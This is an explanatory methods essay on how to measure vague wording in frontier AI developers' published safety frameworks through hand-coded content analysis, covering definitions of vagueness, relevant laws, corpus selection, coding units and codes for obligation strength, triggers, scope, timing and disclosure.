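# Measuring Vagueness in AI Safety Frameworks and Other Small Document Sets by Hand Coding

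## Vague wording, safety frameworks and the method of content analysis

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from those models. Regulators, researchers and journalists read these frameworks to learn what a company has promised, which often depends on the wording. Only a few dozen versions exist, so anyone measuring how vague they are has to read them and sort their statements by written rules, a method social scientists call content analysis.

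Two invented commitments show how wording affects whether a commitment can be checked. One developer writes, "We will test every model for the ability to help build biological weapons before we release it." Another writes, "We may test models for the ability to help build biological weapons, as appropriate." An auditor with access to the first developer's records could check its commitment, because releasing a single untested model would break it. No auditor could show that the second developer had broken its commitment, because "may" allows it to never run a test. Even the first commitment doesn't specify who runs the tests, what method they use, or what result would stop a release, so a developer could keep it with a nearly worthless test.

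Both statements count as commitments under the definition used in Zhu (2026). That paper, *Silent Revision*, studies how developers change their frameworks and defines a commitment as a statement in which the developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may."

### Vagueness and its neighbors

Philosophers usually define vagueness by its borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 meters in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. No further inquiry will settle which he is. By the same test, the wording of a commitment is vague when competent readers cannot settle, in some cases, whether the commitment applies or whether the developer has kept it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that developers often define their risk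 thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable," without any measurable condition.

Philosophers call a borderline case relative if more information could settle it, and absolute if no method of inquiry could. For example, nobody may be able to tell by sight whether a certain boy is obese, but his body mass index may decide it, so the case is relative. Outsiders who read safety frameworks often face relative cases. They cannot tell whether a developer kept a promise because they have not seen the test results, and better wording would not fix that. To judge the wording, a coder has to ask whether a reader with every record would still be unable to tell if the promise was kept.

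The degree of vagueness in a text is also hard to measure. People can imagine borderline cases for almost every ordinary word, so imagined cases barely help to show which words are vaguer. Lanius argues in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?* that it makes sense to call one expression vaguer than another only if more unclear cases actually arise for it. Many commitments in safety frameworks concern capabilities that no model had shown when the developer wrote them, so there are few actual cases and the coder has to guess at the likely ones.

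Several other properties of wording leave readers unsure, and people often call all of them vague.

An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. "Deployment," for example, can mean release to customers or use inside the company, and a developer can specify which with one line in a glossary. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible meanings are very close together, so "tall" could mean "taller than 185 cm" or "taller than 186 cm." Whether or not that theory is correct, vagueness needs a different remedy in practice. To make "severe harm" precise, the developer has to choose a threshold that the ordinary meaning of the words does not supply, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money.

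A general expression covers a wide variety of cases, but it can still be perfectly precise. "Every model we train" is very general but hardly vague. Lanius stresses that generality and vagueness are logically independent, and that people confuse them because most ordinary words are both general and vague. A coder who marks a commitment as vague merely because it is broad makes this mistake.

Underspecification is the omission of a detail that a reader needs to check a commitment, such as who acts, when, or at what threshold. A promise to test every model before release is underspecified. None of its words is especially hard to apply, but it omits who will run the tests and what threshold the model must meet.

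Discretionary language leaves the developer free to act or not. "May test" clearly permits testing without requiring it, so it is not strictly vague. "As appropriate" is vague, because readers can disagree about what is appropriate, and it is usually also underspecified, because the developer has not said who decides. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases like these for significant actions such as pausing development. Looking only for borderline cases would miss "may" on its own, which is perhaps the weakest wording.

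Vague wording can be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Law and Language* compares a speed limit, which is fairly precise, with a rule against careless driving, which has to cover conduct too varied for any single measurement. Lanius adds that lawmakers save time by leaving hard cases open, which gives power to the judges who decide them. Microsoft similarly defends its qualitative capability thresholds as a source of flexibility while methods of assessing risk are still developing. But unlike a legislature that writes "reasonable care" and leaves a court to interpret it, a developer that writes "appropriate safeguards" initially decides for itself what the phrase requires.

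### What a safety framework contains and who publishes one

The first such policy appeared in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that four more companies have since joined them. METR counted twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026.

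The documents have different titles (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework) but share a structure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies "if-then commitments" as a key part of them, meaning that the developer commits to a stated action if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. The "if" side consists of capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and the tests that show whether a model has reached them. The "then" side consists of protections against theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), limits on misuse after release, and conditions for halting deployment or development. Most frameworks also cover oversight and how the developer will update the policy.

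A commitment can be vague in its verb or in the verb's object. Under Amazon's framework, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses one of the framework's thresholds. A coder who looked only at "will" would rate this as a strong commitment, while one who looked only at "appropriate" would rate it as weak, because the word leaves the choice of safeguards open.

Some frameworks lack parts that others have. METR found measures to limit misuse after release in all twelve, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere and NVIDIA write more about risks in particular fields of use than about catastrophic risks. These gaps matter for measurement because a framework that omits a threshold has no threshold wording to code as vague, so a count of vague phrases would make it look more precise than it is.

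### Why the wording now has legal weight

Until 2025 a developer that broke its own framework risked mainly embarrassment. California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies these duties to large frontier developers. These are developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, publish the new version and a justification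 within 30 days.

A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Because the developer writes the framework, it has a reason to keep its commitments vague. "We will test every model" exposes it to a penalty in a way that "we may test models, as appropriate" does not. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The statute gives some protection against empty documents, since failing to publish a compliant framework is also a violation, but it specifies which subjects a framework must cover and includes little about how precise it must be. The statute removes one ambiguity in its own wording by defining "deploy," but it also uses the vague phrase "as appropriate" when it requires developers to review and update their frameworks.

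How much detail California should demand is still undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists this among the state's early choices. In November 2026 the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that cover safety frameworks (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

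Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must then give the EU's AI Office their framework and each update to it. The Code comes closer than SB 53 to regulating vagueness. Its Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define risk tiers that are "measurable" and to include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A threshold defined only as "severe risk" would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that tiers be measurable.

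### Why the tools for company filings do not carry over

Researchers who study corporate annual reports have methods that take less work than reading. They count hedging words, flag phrases that many companies share, or compute how similar this year's text is to last year's. All of these need large samples. The word "may" sometimes grants permission and sometimes expresses a possibility ("a model may reach the threshold"). A program that confuses the two makes errors that tend to average out over thousands of reports but can decide the ranking of twelve. Researchers can call a phrase boilerplate only if it is common in a large pool of comparable companies. Year-to-year similarity works because regulators make companies report on a schedule and under standard headings, so a drop in similarity suggests new content. Framework developers revise and reorganize when they like, and by Zhu's count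 five of the twelve frameworks have only one labeled version. With twelve documents, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to differ from zero at the usual 5 percent level, while with 5,000 it need only exceed 0.03. Neighboring fields have large enough samples for these methods. Zhu cites one study of 32,111 model cards (short documents that describe individual models) and another of more than a million privacy policies.

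### Content analysis, step by step

With so few texts, people can read all of them closely, but each reader may judge them by different standards. Content analysis exists to prevent that. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, quote Bernard Berelson's often-cited 1952 definition, "objective, systematic, and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication." Manifest content is directly visible in a text, such as the presence of the word "may," while latent content has to be interpreted. Whether a competent reader could tell that a developer had kept its word is mostly a matter of latent content, which makes written coding rules more important.

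Content analysis begins with choosing the documents. Zhu, for example, collected developers' standing policies and left out system cards and model cards, because those report what a company did at a single point in time.

The analyst then divides the texts into coding units, each of which receives one code. This decision can change the results more than any other. Suppose a framework contains the sentence "We will test every model before release and may share the results with outside experts." If the unit is the sentence, the coder has to give a single code to a firm promise and an optional one, whereas if the unit is the commitment, each gets its own code.

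The next step is to write the codebook, which contains the definitions, decision rules and examples that coders follow. Good rules save coders from having to settle the same small questions repeatedly. In Zhu's codebook, a list that opens with "including" defines the scope of a commitment, so a developer that drops an item has changed the commitment, whereas a list that opens with "for example" only illustrates it. Zhu also treats present-tense statements such as "we test our models" as commitments of the strongest kind. Another analyst might read that sentence as a description, but the codebook makes the choice visible so that others can dispute it.

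Two or more coders then apply the codebook to the same units, independently and under the same conditions, often after a pilot round on a few texts. The person who designed the study may be one of them, though Lombard and colleagues note that some methodologists object because this weakens the argument that other people could apply the scheme. Some studies now use language models as coders. Zhu used one for a first pass and then reviewed part of its work. The analyst measures how much the coders agree, then settles their disagreements by a stated procedure, called adjudication, to produce the final codes. After adjudication, the analyst counts the codes and compares them across developers or versions.

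### Reliability and validity

Intercoder reliability is the degree to which coders who work independently give the same units the same codes. Raw agreement overstates it because coders sometimes agree by chance. Two coders who flipped coins to decide whether each of 100 units had some property would still agree on about half of them. Analysts therefore prefer coefficients that correct for the agreement expected by chance.

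Validity concerns whether the codes capture the concept that the analyst set out to measure. Lombard and colleagues describe reliability as necessary for validity but insufficient for it. For example, if the codebook defines a vague commitment as one that contains "may" or "as appropriate," coders will agree almost perfectly, but they will miss "we will reduce severe risks to an acceptable level," which contains neither phrase and which nobody could check. Asking coders to rate vagueness from one to five by their own judgment is much closer to the concept, but their ratings will probably vary widely. Much of the skill in designing a codebook lies in making such judgments more consistent while still measuring the intended concept.

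Disagreement is also harder to interpret here than in most content analysis, because competent speakers disagree about borderline cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that people differ over whether an elevator is a vehicle, and that their own answers are inconsistent. So if coders read a description of a developer's conduct and cannot agree on whether it kept a commitment, their disagreement is evidence that the commitment is vague. But disagreement over whether to code the commitment as "vague" counts against the codebook. Better rules will reduce this second kind of disagreement but probably won't eliminate it, because "vague" has borderline cases too. A codebook can stipulate that any threshold without a named test is vague, and coders can then apply that rule consistently. Since no fact about the word "vague" puts the line exactly there, defenders of the rule have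 to argue that it is simple, useful and right about the clear cases.

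## Choosing the documents, versions and units

The first step is to decide which documents to code. Besides its safety framework, a developer may publish model cards, research papers, blog posts and legal compliance documents, any of which can contain a promise about safety. Developers write more precisely in some of these than in others, so the choice of documents can change the result.

### Which documents to include

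SaferAI, the organization behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, considered every public document for its first ratings in 2024, including system cards and published research. For the 2025 study, the team read only the frameworks, for three reasons. First, a framework is a formal commitment to a continuing practice, while a model card or paper may describe something a developer did once. The team gives the example of open-ended red-teaming (probing a model for harms nobody listed in advance), which Anthropic described in 2022. If Anthropic's current policy doesn't mention the practice, readers cannot tell whether the company still follows it. Second, developers differ greatly in how much they publish, so including every document could favor the larger ones. Third, model cards vary in depth even between models from the same developer, so raters cannot apply the same criteria evenly.

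The first reason matters most for measuring vagueness. "We tested this model on 200 questions" is precise, but it doesn't commit the developer to anything for the next model. A coder who mixed such sentences with commitments would make the developer's promises look more precise than they are.

The narrow selection can mislead, because some developers probably do more than they promise and others do less. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The selection also affects rankings. Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in their study, but far behind it on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that draws on broader evidence. Stelling and colleagues attribute this partly to Google DeepMind's discretionary phrasing, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary." A study of wording should detect such phrasing, but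 it is weak evidence of which company is safer.

An inclusion rule also has to go by content, because titles can mislead. Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a "Frontier Governance Framework," but Microsoft's is its main policy and OpenAI's supplements an older one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online list, lists two borderline cases separately from the twelve published policies: Samsung, which has a safety framework for AI that runs on devices, and IBM, which has summarized its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks. Zhu collected each developer's standing policy on catastrophic risk, a rule that would exclude IBM's summary whatever its title.

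### Fixing the versions

Zhu's corpus has 52 entries, made up of 43 framework texts and 9 companion documents published alongside a framework. The 43 framework texts consist of 31 labeled versions, 9 files that developers replaced without changing the label, and 3 Korean-language texts from Naver.

Zhu listed the versions by checking first the developers' own framework pages and version histories, then their announcements, then the Internet Archive's record of when each page changed. Third-party lists could suggest a version, but neither they nor a gap in the numbering could establish that one existed. Meta's earliest entry is labeled 1.1, for example, and Zhu did not assume a missing 1.0. Each retrieved file has a hash, a string of characters computed from the file's contents that changes with any edit. Other researchers can download a framework and compute its hash to check whether they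 have the text that Zhu coded.

Most of the nine file replacements only corrected spelling or repaired formatting, but Meta changed the substance of version 1.1 in at least two places. It deleted "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, so the framework no longer covers a model that is only as capable as the best existing ones. It also changed the condition for withholding a model from release. In a third edit, Meta replaced "i.e." with "e.g." in one definition, which turned a complete list into a list of examples. Zhu judged this edit immaterial, but it could matter in a study of vagueness because readers now have to guess what else belongs on the list.

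A version number is not enough to identify a text. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, dates Meta's version 1.1 to July 14, 2025, in a comparison table, but Zhu dates the first text with that label to February 3. Anyone citing "Meta 1.1" should also give a date and preferably a hash.

Zhu could not retrieve three texts, all early versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, so the loss is not random. Anthropic has withdrawn these versions from the portal that hosts the framework. The current version has a changelog listing what Anthropic says it changed, but readers cannot check it against the earlier texts.

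Naver's 2024 framework is public in English only as a summary page. Summaries leave out details, so a coder would find a great deal of underspecification, some of it caused by the format. Naver later published a full second version, but many details that looked new may only have been missing from the summary. Zhu warns that comparing the two versions therefore overstates the number of additions.

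A study also needs a rule for drafts. Zhu includes two xAI drafts from February 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that the draft contained specific capability thresholds that xAI removed from the final version in August. A corpus without drafts would hide that loss of precision. But a developer that publishes a draft for comment has not yet committed to it, and counting drafts as commitments may discourage developers from publishing them. A study can avoid choosing by labeling drafts and reporting results both with and without them.

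Any selection soon goes out of date. The Future of Life Institute's table, from November 2025, lists five frameworks, and by September 2026 the developers had published newer versions of four. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the fifth, its Preparedness Framework, after a model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattack capability. Zhu recommends that researchers state which version they scored and score again after each revision.

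### Companion documents

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two overlapping policies. When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said that it would use this document to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach and the new document as applying parts of it to legal duties. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53, but it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company makes deployment decisions.

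A researcher who codes only the better-known policies may therefore miss the ones with the most legal weight. Stelling and colleagues chose Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy over its compliance framework because it was more comprehensive. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critique from the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher calls the compliance framework much thinner, saying it has risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them. If that is right, a study of the voluntary policy overstates how precise the enforceable rules are. A researcher who wants to know what California could enforce should code the compliance documents, and add the voluntary policies to cover everything the developers have promised.

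The two kinds of document can define even central terms differently. OpenAI's governance framework defines systemic risk to include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without a number, and leaves legal definitions to separate compliance documents. A coder who read only that policy would record that the term has no threshold. This is correct for the policy but may be wrong for Anthropic's policies as a whole.

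Commitments can also move from one document to another. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained a plan to audit its security program, including a sampling-based audit of security controls and periodic tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0, from February 2026, has no such passage. Zhu first coded the commitment as removed, but on a second look changed the code to "relocated," because the compliance framework states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed." A coder who read only the policy would record a removal and miss that the commitment had survived in a vaguer, much less detailed form. The comparison is still imperfect because Zhu had to use the compliance framework of July 2026. Anthropic had withdrawn the versions that were in force when it removed the commitment from the policy.

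Reading more documents creates the opposite danger of counting one promise twice. The current Responsible Scaling Policy includes a table with a column of planned mitigations, which, according to a footnote, only summarizes commitments made elsewhere. One entry is a plan to make Anthropic's internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. Much the same goal appeared in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a companion document of public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments." The Roadmap gave a target date of January 1, 2027, and a method for checking success, but the table gives neither. Coding both documents would therefore count the promise once as vague and once as fairly precise.

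According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this goal on October 6, 2026, and removed it from the Roadmap on October 19. Anthropic moves goals to this archive when it has either completed or meaningfully changed them, so a goal's absence from the current Roadmap does not show whether Anthropic met it or retreated from it. To find out, a coder has to check the archive or the record of changes on the Roadmap itself.

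The safest procedure is to code each document separately and record where else each promise appears. The analyst can then count each promise once, using the most specific wording to describe everything the developer has promised, or the wording in its compliance documents to describe the developer's legal exposure.

### No document, silence and vague wording

Some cells in a comparison will be blank even after the documents are chosen. The Future of Life Institute's table covers eight companies but lists frameworks for only five, because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published one. Those three should be coded "no document." A framework that doesn't address the subject in question should be coded "silent," and one that addresses it in words too loose to check should be coded "vague." All three codes can easily end up as zeros in a spreadsheet, but only "vague" is evidence about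 how a developer writes.

Suppose a researcher rates how precisely five invented developers state the conditions for halting deployment, from 0 (impossible to check) to 100 (fully checkable).

| Developer | What it has published on halting deployment | Score with blanks kept apart | Score with all three as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A named test and a numerical threshold | 80 | 80 |
| B | A named test without a threshold | 60 | 60 |
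| C | "We may pause deployment as appropriate" | 10 | 0 |
| D | A framework with nothing on halting | silent | 0 |
| E | No framework | no document | 0 |
| Average | | 50 (three developers) | 28 (five developers) |

The three developers that write about halting average 50. The overall average is 28, mostly because the other two, D and E, have written nothing about it. Using the overall average would make the existing text look vaguer than it is. A count of vague phrases would err the other way and make D and E look the most precise.

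Leaving out the blanks can also mislead, because the average can fall when a developer tells its readers slightly more. If D adds the sentence "We may pause deployment," and it also scores 10, the average among developers that address the subject falls from 50 to 40. A developer could also raise its own average by deleting its vaguest passages. The remedy is to report coverage next to precision. In this example, four of the five developers have a framework, three of the five address halting, and those three average 50.

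Stelling and colleagues score a criterion 0 percent if a framework does not mention it and 10 percent if the framework only mentions it, which separates some of these cases. They rated only developers with a framework, so the "no document" case never arises. But averaging the scores mostly hides the difference between no mention and weak wording.

Two further cases should have their own codes. Cohere's framework explicitly excludes nuclear and radiological risks, on the grounds that research on them is methodologically immature. That exclusion is neither silent nor vague, even if readers object to it. A text that exists but nobody can obtain, such as the first version of Anthropic's compliance framework, should have the code "unavailable," because "no document" would wrongly imply that Anthropic never wrote it.

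### Document, section, sentence or commitment

Using the whole framework as the coding unit, with a single code for each, is quick and works for simple facts, such as whether the document has a changelog. It is too coarse for measuring vagueness because most frameworks mix firm promises with optional ones.

Sections are easy to find, but they vary widely in length. In OpenAI's governance framework, the section on assessing and mitigating risk runs to eleven pages, while the section on outside experts is one paragraph of three sentences, each containing "may." Coding by section would give both equal weight. Developers also reorganize their sections, which makes versions hard to compare.

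Sentences are smaller, and coders rarely disagree about where one ends. But a sentence can contain several promises, and much of a framework isn't written in ordinary sentences. One cell in the table of Anthropic's current policy opens with "We will:" and continues with five bullet points, ranging from security research to publishing risk reports. The codebook would need a separate rule for dividing such a list.

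The commitment is the best unit for the question, because readers want to know whether a developer has kept its promises. It is also the hardest unit to identify, so the codebook needs a rule. Zhu's rule counts promises of any strength, including conditional ones, if the grammatical subject is the developer or a named role within it. It excludes descriptions of the risks, definitions of terms, other parties' duties and reports of past tests.

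This rule works well in many cases. For example, Anthropic's policy has a long column of recommendations for what "a frontier developer" should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. The rule leaves those sentences out because Anthropic is not their subject.

However, requiring the developer to be the grammatical subject is too strict for a study of vagueness. OpenAI writes that potential safety incidents "are triaged, investigated, escalated, and remediated as appropriate." The subject is the incidents, so read literally, the rule would not count this sentence as a commitment. But the sentence clearly describes what OpenAI undertakes to do, and the passive voice leaves out who does it. Excluding such sentences would discard some of the most underspecified promises in the corpus. Zhu seems to apply the rule more loosely than it is written, since one of the examples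 used to guide the coding is "The safety case will be updated through red-teaming." A better rule would include any sentence in which the developer is the subject or is clearly the one who must act.

Definitions need similar care. OpenAI's second risk tier for biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance." Zhu's rule excludes that phrase because it is part of a definition, but it makes every commitment triggered by the tier vague as well. One solution is to code each definition once and link it to the commitments that depend on it. The analyst can then report how many commitments depend on a vague definition without counting the same phrase as a separate fault in each one.

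### What to divide by

Frameworks differ in length, so researchers usually report the share of commitments that are vague, or the number of vague commitments per 1,000 words, instead of a raw count. Both measures depend on how the coder counts commitments. For example, a hypothetical 2,000-word framework has ten commitments, four of them vague. One of the four reads, "We may test for biological, chemical and cyber risks, as appropriate." A coder could treat it as one commitment with three subjects or as three commitments. Counting it as three raises the vague share from 40% to 50% and the rate from two to three per 1,000 words. The same choice arises for a precise commitment that contains a list.

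| Way of counting | Vague | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each list as one commitment | 4 | 10 commitments | 40% |
| Vague list split into three | 6 | 12 commitments | 50% |
| Precise list split into three | 4 | 12 commitments | 33% |
| Vague commitments per 1,000 words | 4 | 2,000 words | 2.0 |
| The same, with 6,000 words of background added | 4 | 8,000 words | 0.5 |

The promises are worded identically in every row, yet the vague share ranges from 33 to 50 percent. Short documents are the most sensitive to how commitments are divided. Zhu traced 17 commitments from Naver's summary page and 73 from Anthropic's first policy. If about 40 percent of each were vague, splitting one vague commitment into three would raise Naver's share by about six percentage points and Anthropic's by less than two. Differences of that size can easily change how twelve developers rank.

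The codebook should therefore fix a splitting rule before coding begins. One option is to split whenever the developer could keep one part and break another. This follows the idea of a commitment closely, but it can produce very many units, because a developer could keep a promise to test "every model" for one model and break it for the next. A more practical option is to start a new unit only when the action, actor or triggering condition changes, and to treat a list of subjects as the scope of a single commitment. Under this rule, the sentence about biological, chemical and cyber risks is one unit. Zhu treats lists in much the same way, and also recalculated the main results by section to see how much they depended on the choice of unit.

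Dividing by length causes a more serious problem. In the last row of the table, the developer has added 6,000 words about the benefits and dangers of AI, and its rate of vague commitments has fallen by three quarters even though it has promised nothing new. Real frameworks contain plenty of text that makes no commitments, including Anthropic's recommendations to the whole industry and OpenAI's descriptions of risk tiers. The share of commitments that are vague is a better measure of how vague the promises are, though a rate per 1,000 words does show how often someone reading from beginning to end would come across a vague promise.

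## Writing codes for vague language

To report what share of a developer's commitments are vague, a coder needs a rule for calling a commitment vague. Rating every commitment on a single scale, say from one to five, is the simplest approach, but it hides what makes a commitment vague. Naver's 2024 framework included the sentence "Our goal is to have AI systems evaluated quarterly," which gives an exact interval but only states a goal. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework included "The safety case will be updated through red-teaming," which is firm but doesn't say when. (A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.) A coder might reasonably give both sentences a three. Someone who saw only the scores would not know that Naver could improve its sentence by changing the verb, and Google DeepMind by adding a date.

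Several narrow codes preserve this information. Seven questions cover most of what a reader needs to check a commitment: how strongly it binds the developer, what triggers it, who acts, what it covers, when the developer must act, what the developer will disclose, and what follows from a bad result. The question about timing is added here, and the other six come from Zhu's codebook, which uses them to decide whether a revision has materially changed a commitment. Zhu decided against coding only the strength of obligation because most of the material changes in the corpus are changes of scope, actor and consequence.

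The strength of obligation needs its own scale. For each of the other six questions, a coder can mark the text's answer as precise, vague, discretionary, omitted or not applicable. "Omitted" means that a commitment lacks a detail, while "silent" still describes a framework that doesn't address a subject at all. Some phrases need two codes. For example, "as appropriate" is both vague and discretionary.

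A single rating is quick, and it lets a reader react to faults that nobody anticipated, such as two precise clauses that contradict each other. Narrow codes are also hard to combine. If a commitment is called vague whenever any of its answers is vague, seven questions will put most commitments in that category. For example, if each answer had an independent 20 percent chance of being vague, 79 percent of commitments would have at least one vague answer. It is usually better to report the dimensions separately, for instance by saying that a third of a developer's commitments have a vague trigger.

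Averaging also has problems. In *ViCLOUD*, Kotal, Joshi and Joshi scored the privacy policies and terms of service of 115 cloud companies by averaging three measures with equal weights: the frequency of words with several meanings, the frequency of vague terms, and reading difficulty. A policy full of long sentences can therefore get the same score as one full of "may." The method also rescales each measure so that the lowest document in the sample gets zero and the highest gets one. Adding an unusually vague twelfth document to a sample could therefore lower the scores of the other eleven, even though their text is unchanged.

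### The strength of the obligation

Zhu's codebook ranks commitments on a ladder with four rungs.

| Rung | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1 | must, will, commit to, or a present-tense description of a practice |
| 2 | intend to, aim to, expect to |
| 3 | may, could, consider |
| 4 | recommend, encourage |

The definition of a commitment extends only as far as "may," so the fourth rung is mainly useful for recording that a developer has turned a promise into advice. The ladder ranks the rungs but doesn't measure the distances between them. The step from "will" to "aim to" might not be as large as the step from "aim to" to "may," so an average rung of 1.8 has no clear meaning. Reporting the share of commitments on each rung avoids this problem.

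Moving down the ladder mostly gives the developer more discretion. The second rung is the most likely to be vague in the strict sense, because readers can disagree about how much effort a developer must make to have "aimed" to do something.

Sentences often contain words from two rungs. "We will consider pausing" has "will" from the first and "consider" from the third. A sensible rule is to code the sentence by the weakest word that governs the action the reader cares about. Here that action is pausing, so the sentence belongs on the third rung. The rule needs an exception for "may not," which usually prohibits something and so belongs on the first rung.

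"Should" is harder to code because it does not appear on the ladder and can express either a duty or a recommendation. Naver wrote that its models "should be subject to periodic reviews," and Zhu traced this passage as a commitment, but coders using the ladder might put it on the first rung or the fourth. The codebook needs a rule, perhaps treating "should" as a second-rung word when developers describe their own conduct and as a recommendation when they address others.

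A strong verb can also commit a company to a modest action. The security-audit commitment in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, was only to "develop plans," so the company could have kept it without carrying out an audit. Stelling and colleagues find that developers across the industry similarly tend to commit to developing safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. The ladder alone would overrate such promises. Coders should put them on the first rung, because the promise to plan is firm, and then record the plan, not the audit, as the promised action.

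### Triggers, actors and scope

A trigger is precise if it names an observable event, or a measure together with a value. It is vague if it depends on a word of degree, such as "substantial," without a measure. For example, xAI's December 2025 framework set a precise criterion: a model could be deployed only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The June 2026 version instead refers vaguely to criteria for deciding whether each risk is "acceptable." The MASK criterion may be far too lenient, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass, but the code for vagueness should ignore this because leniency is a separate property.

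The usual borderline case is a vague word with an explanation nearby. Anthropic's version 2.2 required a full assessment when a model was "notably more performant" than earlier ones. The phrase is vague on its own, but Anthropic defined it in parentheses as at least a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute," its measure of the scale of training, so the coder should mark the trigger as precise. Before coding any term as vague, a coder should check the rest of the sentence, the footnotes and the glossary. *VASH* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in privacy policies, where a specific term explains a general one, and calls it "false vagueness." Its automated method found about eight instances in the average policy. However, the method scores broad terms such as "information" as vaguer than narrow ones such as "email address," so it comes closer to measuring generality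 than vagueness.

The code for the actor depends on whether a reader could identify the person or body that has to act. A named committee or job title is precise, "relevant teams" is vague, and a passive sentence with no agent omits the actor. "We" is the borderline case because it identifies only the company. That is enough for a promise to run a test, since any employee could run it. It isn't enough for a decision to release a dangerous model, because readers need to know who can approve or stop the release. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The codebook might therefore accept "we" for actions but require a named role or body for decisions.

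Scope is what a commitment covers, such as which models, risks or stages of development. Much of the difficulty in coding it comes from lists. Under Zhu's rule, a list after "including" fixes the scope, while a list after "for example", "e.g." or "such as" only illustrates it. Lawyers usually presume that a list after "include" is incomplete. Zhu considers the rule consistent with this presumption, because even an incomplete list guarantees coverage of every item it names.

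A study of vagueness has to go a little further, because the list after "including" sets a minimum and leaves the rest open. Suppose a developer promises to test for "severe risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks." It has to test for those two, but readers can still disagree about which other risks are severe. The coder should record a precise minimum and a vague remainder. Zhu's treatment of "such as" is more debatable, since most readers would take "severe risks such as cyberattacks" to mean that cyberattacks are covered too. The rule is a convention that makes coding consistent, and researchers could reasonably choose the opposite one, provided they did so before seeing which developers would benefit.

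### Timing, disclosure and consequences

Zhu has no separate dimension for timing, which makes some changes hard to classify. Microsoft used to promise an explicit discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve, and it now promises one at least every twelve months. Zhu codes this as a weakening, which seems right, but none of the six dimensions clearly covers it. A code for timing lets the analyst record that Microsoft halved the frequency and that both versions are precise.

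Timing is precise if the text gives a date, an interval or an order of events, as in "before release." Words such as "promptly," "regularly" and "periodic" are vague. Coders will sometimes confuse timing with triggers, because one phrase can contain both. In "within 30 days of a serious incident," the incident is the trigger that sets off the duty, and the timing is the 30 days the developer has to act. A commitment can have one without the other.

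The disclosure code covers what information the developer will share and with whom. "We will publish our test results" doesn't specify whether a summary is enough, so the coder should mark the level of detail as omitted. The audience can also make a case borderline. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, the plan for security audits included sharing the findings with management "on an appropriate cadence," which is disclosure only within the company. The codebook should record the audience separately so that internal reports don't count as transparency.

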